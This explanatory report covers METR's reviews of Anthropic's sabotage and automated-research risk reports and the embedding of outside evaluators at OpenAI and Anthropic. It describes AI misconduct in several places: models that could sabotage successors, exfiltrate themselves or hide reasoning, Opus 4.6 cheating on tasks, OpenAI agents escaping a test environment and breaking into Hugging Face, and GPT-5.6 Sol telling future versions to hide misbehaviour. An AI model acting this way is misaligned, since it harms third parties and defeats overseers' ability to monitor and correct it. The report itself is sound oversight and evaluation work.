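METR ran its own tests on GPT-5, but with Anthropic it has mostly reviewed the company's written arguments that the risk from its models is low, looking for weaknesses. It published five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. METR agreed each time that the risk was low, but in May 2026 it also found that Anthropic's evidence did not support that conclusion.

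### Grading an argument claim by claim

METR's first review covered a report by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for duties that its safety framework might later impose, and published it with one review by its own staff and one by METR.

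Anthropic considered nine ways sabotage could happen. For example, a model might hide flaws in code to help a later model, corrupt the data that Anthropic uses to train its successors, or copy itself out of the company's systems. Anthropic also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while working on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

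METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) splits this argument into 16 claims and asks three questions about each:

- Information: did Anthropic explain its evidence clearly, or could it easily have added something useful?
- Rigour: does the reasoning support the claim?
- Agreement: does METR believe the claim, given this evidence and any from elsewhere?

METR could rate a claim "sufficient", "non-critical" or "critical" on information and rigour. A "non-critical" rating meant that METR had found at least one significant problem, but none that changed the main conclusion. METR found no critical problems, which would have made it significantly disagree with that conclusion. It fully agreed with 14 of the 16 claims and mostly agreed with the other two.

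The separate grades let METR accept a claim while criticising the case for it, a distinction that a single verdict on the whole report would have hidden. For instance, Anthropic argued that a model would need to take complex actions to corrupt training data, but did not explain how it judged their complexity. METR graded the information on this claim non-critical and still agreed that this route added little risk.

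METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might reason about harmful aims without writing that reasoning down, so Anthropic's tests would not reveal it. This slightly reduced METR's confidence, but METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

### Testing Anthropic's answers

METR read the report without redactions, a draft of the internal review, and samples of data from Anthropic's behavioral tests of Opus 4. It also saw the internal evidence Anthropic used to decide that the model had not reached a higher danger threshold for autonomy.

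As with GPT-5, METR asked for written representations, using a checklist of ten assumptions. These included that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability, and that METR's access let it get results about as good as Anthropic's best internal results. METR published the questions but not the answers.

This time METR also tried to test the answers. It asked Anthropic to let employees read them, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could contact other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published, and that person's account did not differ substantially from Anthropic's.

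One interview is a weak test. Suppose a fifth of the employees with relevant knowledge could have contradicted one of the answers. A single interview with a randomly chosen employee would have a 20% chance of reaching one of them, and ten interviews would have an 89% chance:

chance of reaching at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.2)^10 ≈ 89%

METR achieved more by asking follow-up questions. Anthropic first said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. If that was wrong, innocent-looking reasoning would prove little, as with GPT-5. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR attributed the mistake to miscommunication inside the company. The follow-up worked because Anthropic was willing to recheck its answer and report what it found.

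Anthropic also gave METR estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. These estimates supported the argument that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessors. METR could ask how Anthropic had calculated them but could not directly check them.

An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, a few of them new. Anthropic had fixed many of the original problems by then, so the review improved the report before the public saw it. The favourable verdict therefore applies to an argument that METR had helped to correct, and is poor evidence of how well Anthropic reasons when it doesn't expect a review.

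### The Opus 4.6 sabotage report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, applies the same method to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR asked more than two dozen questions and again agreed with Anthropic, this time that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it found significant problems in the reasoning for seven of the 15 claims, compared with three of 16 in the first review.

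METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from the company's tests. The model might recognise that it was being tested, and METR knew of some mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed. While measuring time horizons, METR had also found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though its methods of looking for cheating were not identical for the two models. METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

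METR listed the two significant and six minor issues it had removed after Anthropic revised the report. It also marked the places where private messages from Anthropic had changed its mind. For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that rewarded a model for seeking power. Anthropic told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and staff had done a basic check of those. Because of this and other details about the scan, METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

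In another message, Anthropic disclosed flaws in a covert sabotage experiment that had probably made Opus 4.6 look more capable than it was. METR then became slightly less worried about that result and slightly more worried about undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

### The staff survey in the February 2026 risk report

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so those tests could no longer show how capable it was. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed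 it could.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, explains how Anthropic arrived at that result. At first, three employees answered that it was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify their answers. Four then gave the lowest answer, but the fifth never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a "no".

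| Could Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher? | At first | After follow-up | As Anthropic reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely (below 50%) | 11 | 15 | 16 |
| Likely or already possible | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In its March review, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers. It learned of the missing answer only when Anthropic shared more about the follow-ups.

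The miscount was easy to correct, but the survey had worse faults. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The result would have been the same whether all 16 employees thought the chance was 40% or zero, so the survey couldn't show that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people give any percentage.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told employees at the start that it would use the survey to rule a danger threshold in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied higher risk, and not with the other 11, some of whom might have been too optimistic about safety. The follow-ups could therefore only make the model look safer. METR had no reason to believe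 that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

The survey was also small. If a share *s* of Anthropic's researchers believed that the model could replace an entry-level colleague, the chance that a random sample of 16 would include none of them is:

chance of missing them all = (1 − *s*)^16

If the share is 10%, the chance is 19%. A larger sample would reduce this problem but would not help if employees in general misjudge what AI can do. Because of its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, METR is sceptical that people are good at judging AI's effect on their own work.

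The argument had two gaps that even a perfect survey would not have filled. Anthropic had tried to show that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, but AI progress could speed up dramatically without full automation, for example if models ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the overall direction. Anthropic also assumed that AI research would give early warning of automation in other dangerous fields, such as biology. METR thought this was probably right but wanted Anthropic to argue for it.

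### Accepting the conclusion on other evidence

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It accepted the conclusion mainly because of other evidence. METR's own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and in months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research.

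Public use works here like a second check with a high detection rate. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that the model could automate such research, and a flawed survey would have revealed this ability 30% of the time. By the formula for a clean report, the chance is still 7.2% after the survey finds nothing. If months of public use would have revealed the ability 90% of the time, the absence of any reports lowers the original 10% to 1.1%. These figures are illustrative, but they show how METR could reject the argument but still accept its conclusion.

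Most of this evidence arrives only after release, which is a serious drawback. Anthropic could not have used months of public experience to decide whether Opus 4.6 was safe to release, and there would never be any for a model used only inside the company. The review also came too late to cover Anthropic's strongest model. In a reply quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Dario Amodei wrote that the company first had models of its more powerful Mythos class in February, but METR's conclusion in May applied only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

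METR published two versions of the May review. It recommends the first, which covers the report as Anthropic originally wrote it. The second accounts for two corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic would disclose that one employee had never directly answered the question, and it would add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements that employees were asked to imagine. These corrections removed one significant issue and one minor one, but they didn't change the verdict because they made the description of the survey more accurate without adding evidence about the model.

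| Review | Claims graded | Significant problems in the reasoning | METR's agreement | Did Anthropic's evidence support its main conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | 16 | 3 | 14 agree, 2 mostly agree | Yes |
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | 15 | 7 | 10 agree, 4 mostly agree, 1 uncertain | Largely, though METR also relied on weeks of public use |
| May 2026, automated research by Opus 4.6 | 5 | 3 | 4 agree, 1 uncertain | No |

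The verdicts differ mainly because some arguments depended more than others on a single piece of evidence. In the 2025 sabotage report, Anthropic combined tests of ability, tests of behaviour, comparisons with earlier models and a description of its safeguards. METR could doubt one of these and still accept the conclusion. The section on automated research relied so heavily on the survey that it failed when the survey did. METR had already objected to the survey in March, but in the sabotage report the survey was only part of the case.

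### Comments on what the public cannot see

Outsiders can read only the public versions of these reports, so in 2025 Anthropic asked METR to comment on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had redacted, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had fairly balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether the redactions affected any of METR's disagreements.

The redactions in the first report were small, and Anthropic marked each one in the text. Most concerned how Anthropic trained its models. METR agreed that the redactions were justified, but two of them, about differences between models, mattered to its assessment. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers what kind of information it had shared with METR about those differences.

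The Opus 4.6 sabotage report had five redactions. METR found these reasonable too, although it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. It also suggested a more accurate label for a passage that Anthropic removed for "public safety reasons", since the passage concerned the company's operational security as well.

Comments like these let readers know whether a redaction matters without revealing what was redacted. They are most useful when the redactions are small. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a much deeper study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could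 and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what was driving the speed-up would help other companies go faster. That concern is reasonable, but it grows as AI speeds up research more, so the public may see the least evidence when the risk is highest.

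### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next Risk Report, with very different levels of access for each. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They relied only on the internal version of the report. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

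For the section on automated research, METR used the extensive private data from its November study. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time from the models Anthropic had on July 15, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two sections deal with different risks, so this does not prove that greater access led to the tougher finding. It does show that a developer and a reviewer can agree on the level of risk but disagree about whether a warning threshold has been crossed.

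### A gap in the biological safeguards

The August report also disclosed a failure in Anthropic's protections against biological weapons. The company had left its classifiers for such weapons switched off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic also downgraded its February verdict.

A reviewer who read a well-argued chapter on biological safeguards would probably not have found this, because the people who wrote it might not have known either. As with unapproved exemptions from the safeguards, the reviewer would have had to check a record of all traffic to the models to see which exchanges the classifiers had screened.

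SecureBio, which had worked with OpenAI on biological tests of gpt-oss, has also reported on an Anthropic Risk Report. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a forum post about a later model, cites SecureBio's report when describing the minimum access that a reviewer of chemical and biological risks needs: all the non-public data behind the company's decision and answers to follow-up questions. The post criticises Anthropic for disclosing no such outside assessment for Mythos 5.1, even though the company relied largely on subjective evidence and had become less confident in its own assessment. Such access would help a reviewer judge whether the data support the decision, but it might not reveal a safeguard that was switched off unless Anthropic had already collected data on it.

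### Statements that METR could not check

METR could find unclear definitions, unsupported steps and badly designed questions by reading carefully. Its follow-up questions led to the corrections about training pressure and the missing survey answer, but in both cases Anthropic supplied the facts. The table gives examples of statements that a light review has to accept and tests that a fuller check could add.

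| Statement | What a fuller check could do |
|---|---|
| Opus 4 used only so much more computing power than earlier models | Recalculate the figure from training logs |
| Training put little pressure on the model's reasoning | Inspect the training code and a sample of the rewards |
| Follow-ups did not push employees to change their survey answers | Read the messages and interview the five employees |
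| Staff checked the training tasks that the automated scan had missed | Repeat the check on a random sample of those tasks |
| Classifiers cover all the traffic they should | Compare traffic records with classifier logs |

When METR published the first review, it said that it had to assume Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and warned that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. Such a developer could leave a worrying experiment out of the files it shared, or tell employees in advance what to say. METR's grades for information and rigour might not fall, because a dishonest report can be clear and well argued.

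Anthropic also had the right to veto, as well as redact, the March, May and October 2026 reviews, but it did not veto any of them. While METR worked on the March and May reviews, Anthropic allowed it to say publicly that they were under way, so outsiders might have noticed if either had never appeared. METR wants to limit the company's control over future reviews to redactions.

### Outside review in Anthropic's policy

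Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not require an outside review of every Risk Report. Under version 3.0, the company plans to publish a report every three to six months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes its commitment to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public reviews of these reports. A compliance reviewer would have trouble testing this commitment, because Anthropic could publish several reports without any review and still say it was working towards that practice. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic can change the policy at any time.

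Anthropic has since changed the governance and review of these reports and added a new threshold for the automation of AI research, according to the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review, but according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so for the August report when he wrote.

METR's two reviews of that report also fall short of the comprehensive review that the policy describes. They cover misalignment and automated research but not the third main subject, chemical and biological weapons. Reviewing a report section by section also does little to address risks that have no section. Anthropic left cyberattacks out of the main risks it assessed, which Mowshowitz thought odd, and a reviewer assigned only to grade the claims in one section would not cover that risk.

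## Outside evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic

When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, it often had to take the company's word for facts it couldn't check from outside. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic let evaluators work on their premises and examine some of the records themselves. OpenAI began with an investigation of a single incident, which METR reported in August. Anthropic gave a METR team much wider access in October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in November.

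| | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, October | OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Two people from METR, one from Redwood Research | Six people from METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Scope | Seven questions about one incident | Risks, incidents and safety practices | A separate remit for each evaluator |
| Time | Six days | Continuing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
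| Access to people | Nine researchers, at METR's request | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | For Apollo, employees OpenAI has approved |
| Access to systems | Records that OpenAI supplied | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams have | Models, data and records relevant to each remit |
| What the company can redact | Any non-public information | A few categories fixed in advance | Confidential information |
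| Right to publish | After redaction | Without prior approval, subject to those redactions | After redaction; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms under which three outsiders then investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices.

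METR had just published its view of what such an investigation should cover. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data to find out why the models had misbehaved. The investigation it agreed with OpenAI was much narrower. Six of the seven questions resembled ones METR had proposed, such as which models took part and how they reasoned. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test's design had contributed to the misbehaviour.

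The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. It also did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or of its plans to fix them. These questions matter more for future risk than most of the seven METR answered.

OpenAI also chose the period to be examined, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records METR reviewed came from the last week. Related events had begun in May and continued after July 13. METR could compare OpenAI's reason for the end date with Hugging Face's account, but its remit did not include checking the reason for the start date.

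The investigators could not query the model behind most of the activity, so they could not rerun the test with small changes to see what had caused the behaviour. OpenAI said it had also withdrawn the model from its own researchers. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly either, and had to ask for data.

OpenAI first planned to host the evaluators for two days. It gave them about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August to clear up questions about the data. When their second report still noted gaps, OpenAI invited them for another two days and gave them a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had.

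METR then tested whether the records were complete. It drew a random sample of 100 entries from a separate log of the agents' activity and looked for the transcript behind each one. It concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity in that log. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, the transcripts themselves captured a little over 90%. A sample of 100 is large enough for this purpose. If agents missing from the data had produced 5% of the activity, the chance of drawing none of their entries would be:

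0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%

This kind of test distinguishes a full check from a light one, and METR could do it only because OpenAI agreed to extend the visit. If the visit had ended after the original two days, METR's conclusions would have rested on transcripts that OpenAI had picked.

### Using AI to read the records

The roughly 1,300 transcripts were far too long for three people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, they would have needed more than 20 years of full-time reading at 250 words a minute.

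METR therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. OpenAI provided free use of its models, which METR valued at about $400,000, and raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, so the investigators couldn't check all of that by hand either.

Some of the AI agents' analysis was wrong. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to accept the reasoning of the agents they were studying. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI analysis "very credulous", according to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express.

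The investigators mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR noticed no deliberate deception in the analysis but was not confident it would have detected any. Rereading a sample of the transcripts with another company's model would have given some indication of how much the findings depended on the choice of model. Without AI, though, METR could not have done a similar analysis in the time it had.

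### OpenAI's redactions and METR's defence

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to OpenAI had more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the text.

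The Indian Express objected that OpenAI had dictated the terms, limited the scope to one week and let the researchers in for only a few days. OpenAI published its own 38-page account on the same day as METR's 91-page report. OpenAI's account covered the whole two months in less depth, and METR had no chance to check it beforehand.

The investigators conceded part of the criticism. They wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. After hearing from OpenAI, they changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in places, but they stood by their substantive conclusions. They also praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and supplying more data than it had first offered.

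Their defence is convincing about the facts they reported, many of which embarrassed OpenAI. It is less convincing about what they chose to emphasise, because readers can't compare the published version with the one METR would have written if it didn't need to be invited back. METR took no payment, but it depended on OpenAI's goodwill, as it did on other developers' goodwill in its work for them.

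While this investigation was under way, another METR employee and another Redwood researcher were finishing a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring under stricter terms. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and that their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it, and they had not verified OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards.

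### Anthropic's three tiers

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies as the first step of a plan to slow the pace of AI development. Anthropic announced its own scheme on October 15. It sorts evaluators into three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, including SecureBio | Enough for a narrow review | Needs Anthropic's permission |
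| Middle | More information | No permission needed |
| Highest, so far only METR | Close to that of an employee | No permission needed; Anthropic can redact a few kinds of information |

The six METR employees with the most access have desks, company laptops and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. This access goes well beyond that of the August investigation, because the evaluators can follow up on what they find without first agreeing on a question with the company.

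Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* lists customer data, protected exchanges with lawyers and model architecture as off limits to the evaluators. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work with other developers could leak the architecture. It says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. To limit leaks, the six evaluators can't share what they learn even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

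METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic being able to veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that it has set in advance, which broadly match the information it withholds. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly and describe the kind of information involved without revealing it. Readers would then know that the two disagreed. For some redactions in METR's earlier work, readers had no way to learn of a disagreement.

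How much this protects readers depends on how Anthropic interprets the categories. METR's heavily redacted November study of AI research at Anthropic was not part of the embedded scheme, according to Sam McCandlish's statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat. If "model architecture" covers only the design of the models, Anthropic could not make the same redactions to a report from the embedded team. If it covers anything about how Anthropic trains models or uses computing power, the embedded team's reports could be as hard to check as METR's study.

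### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider, so regulators keep people there who can notice dangerous behaviour early. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer, which can use a risky model internally for months before the public hears of it.

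The METR team is smaller than the teams that examine large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Regulators assign whole teams of rotating examiners to large banks, and the examiners follow procedures developed over decades. Krell expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents that employee-level access brings, and to leave some of them unread. The team therefore has good reason to test a few important claims thoroughly instead of trying to follow everything.

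Rotation also matters because examiners who spend years among the same bankers may come to see things as the bankers do. METR has already acknowledged that its relationships with developers influence how it writes about them.

The greater difference is that bank examiners have legal power. A bank must show examiners its books and can't send them away, and regulators can order it to change what it is doing. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and if it found that a model was too dangerous to use, it could only tell the company and the public. But METR can publish its findings, whereas regulators normally keep examiners' findings about a particular bank confidential, partly to avoid causing a run on it. METR's main power is therefore over Anthropic's reputation, so the limits on redaction matter more for METR than they would for a bank examiner.

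### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its agreements on November 16, 2026, and said they also supported its commitments under a White House accord on AI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to give assessors access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Each assessor has a different job.

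| Assessor | Remit | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its tests and monitors missed | One training run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
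| Goodfire | The calculations inside models, to help monitor and correct training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

In reinforcement learning, a model is trained by attempting tasks and getting rewards for doing well. METR can set its own priorities within the run it is examining, but OpenAI acknowledged that this is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on a wider test of OpenAI's monitors but have not settled its scope. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results influence decisions about releasing a model.

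Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to assurance. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main job is to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

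### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's assessment is the most like an assurance job because it starts from specific claims. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether:

1. training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions;
2. demanding tests do not bring out subversion;
3. models have not attempted subversion during internal use;
4. the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

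The work will take about 500 working days in total, compared with at most 18 on the premises for the August investigation. Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining claims, and in each it will list the questions it could not assess.

The first claim requires access that evaluators rarely get. Apollo Research argues that testing only the finished model will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't share. An evaluator who can see earlier versions and the rewards they received may find the behaviour before the model learns to hide it. OpenAI has reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and misbehaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

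The third claim is hard to establish because a few exceptions among a huge number of sessions would disprove it. Let *r* be the share of sessions in which a model attempts subversion, and *d* the chance that whoever checks such a session recognises the attempt. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one attempt, Apollo would need to check a random sample of about:

number of sessions = 3 / (*r* × *d*)

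If a model attempts subversion once in a million sessions and the checker recognises half the attempts, the sample must contain about six million sessions. Only automated monitors could read that many, and they rely largely on the model's written reasoning. The third claim therefore depends on the fourth. If models could plan subversion without writing anything suspicious, *d* would be close to zero and a clean record would be very weak evidence.

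The formula also assumes a random sample from all internal use. OpenAI and Apollo have agreed on particular models and periods, so a clean result would not be direct evidence about other models or periods. OpenAI can withhold data for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has promised not to withhold any merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo would find that promise hard to check, since it would have to know what the withheld data contained.

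### What employees can tell Apollo

Apollo can interview only employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. This makes interviews a much weaker test than if Apollo chose employees at random, because a group approved by the company may be less likely to include someone who knows that a claim is wrong, even if the company chose them in good faith for their expertise.

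Apollo also can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an OpenAI employee mentions to Apollo that the monitors on an internal research tool were off for two weeks. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the monitoring records. If it has no access to those records, it has to ask OpenAI to attest to the gap. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers that the missing attestation limits its conclusion about internal use, but it can't disclose the gap.

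The rule's purpose is sensible, because employees can be mistaken and Apollo should look for better evidence than a remark in a meeting. But when Apollo asks for an attestation, it has to tell OpenAI what it has heard. If only a few approved employees could have known about the monitors, managers might guess who told Apollo. Apollo could make this less likely by looking for records first and asking about several topics at once.

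Apollo negotiated the right to explain its terms publicly and has said that a properly independent assessment would require employee-level access. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* gives a reason for such access from John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety organisation. He argues that if a model does well on a test of whether it resists shutdown, only someone who can see the training data and logs can tell whether the developer trained it to pass.

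### The dispute over employee-like access

On September 12, the day Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Several researchers argue that the November agreements fall far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the agreements are very narrow in scope, that only two of the four assessors really seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Those messages would let evaluators see what employees tell one another in private.

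OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it has a process for giving statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, called the access deep and said it covers the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims.

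Both descriptions can be accurate. An assessor may see more about one training run than most OpenAI employees do and still have no way to discover a problem elsewhere in the company. An employee can usually ask a colleague a question without prior approval, and Apollo generally can't, so OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise in its ordinary sense. It could still do so in a later phase, and Mowshowitz considers the agreements a worthwhile first step.

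### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's relations with outside evaluators were already in dispute when it announced the agreements. Around the start of October, it had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the investigators in August.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing. The three researchers believe OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outsiders, and they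 feared it would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR.

OpenAI denies this, saying in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations in an open letter from the three, which urged it to keep working with outside researchers. OpenAI's agreement with METR six weeks later counts against the fear that it would cut METR off, although Korbak saw the restricted access as a quiet retreat from Altman's promise.

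Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the evidence behind the dismissals. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. A list of approved employees could help, because people on it know the company allows them to talk. But everyone else has more reason to keep quiet, including anyone who has noticed a problem that the approved employees don't know about.

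### How close these arrangements come to full assurance

The August investigation came close to full assurance on a few factual questions. METR tested whether its records were complete and could confidently identify which models had taken part during the agreed dates. Its answers about how the agents reasoned are less certain, because they depended heavily on unreliable AI analysis.

Anthropic's top tier offers the best chance of full assurance on a wider range of claims. A team with access to internal tools could itself look for failures like the gap in Anthropic's biological safeguards, perhaps without reading any customer data. It could also do a compliance review, since it has the right to publish on safety practices. The embedded team does not appear to have published a report yet.

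At OpenAI, METR and Apollo could each reach full assurance on a narrow claim, such as what happened in one training run, if the records are complete. Transluce's work will be closer to a methodology review, with its own tests. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its safety framework, which Mowshowitz considers an evaluator's main job. Their current assignments also don't cover OpenAI's claim that it monitors every agentic application of Astra, though METR's proposed test of the monitors might.

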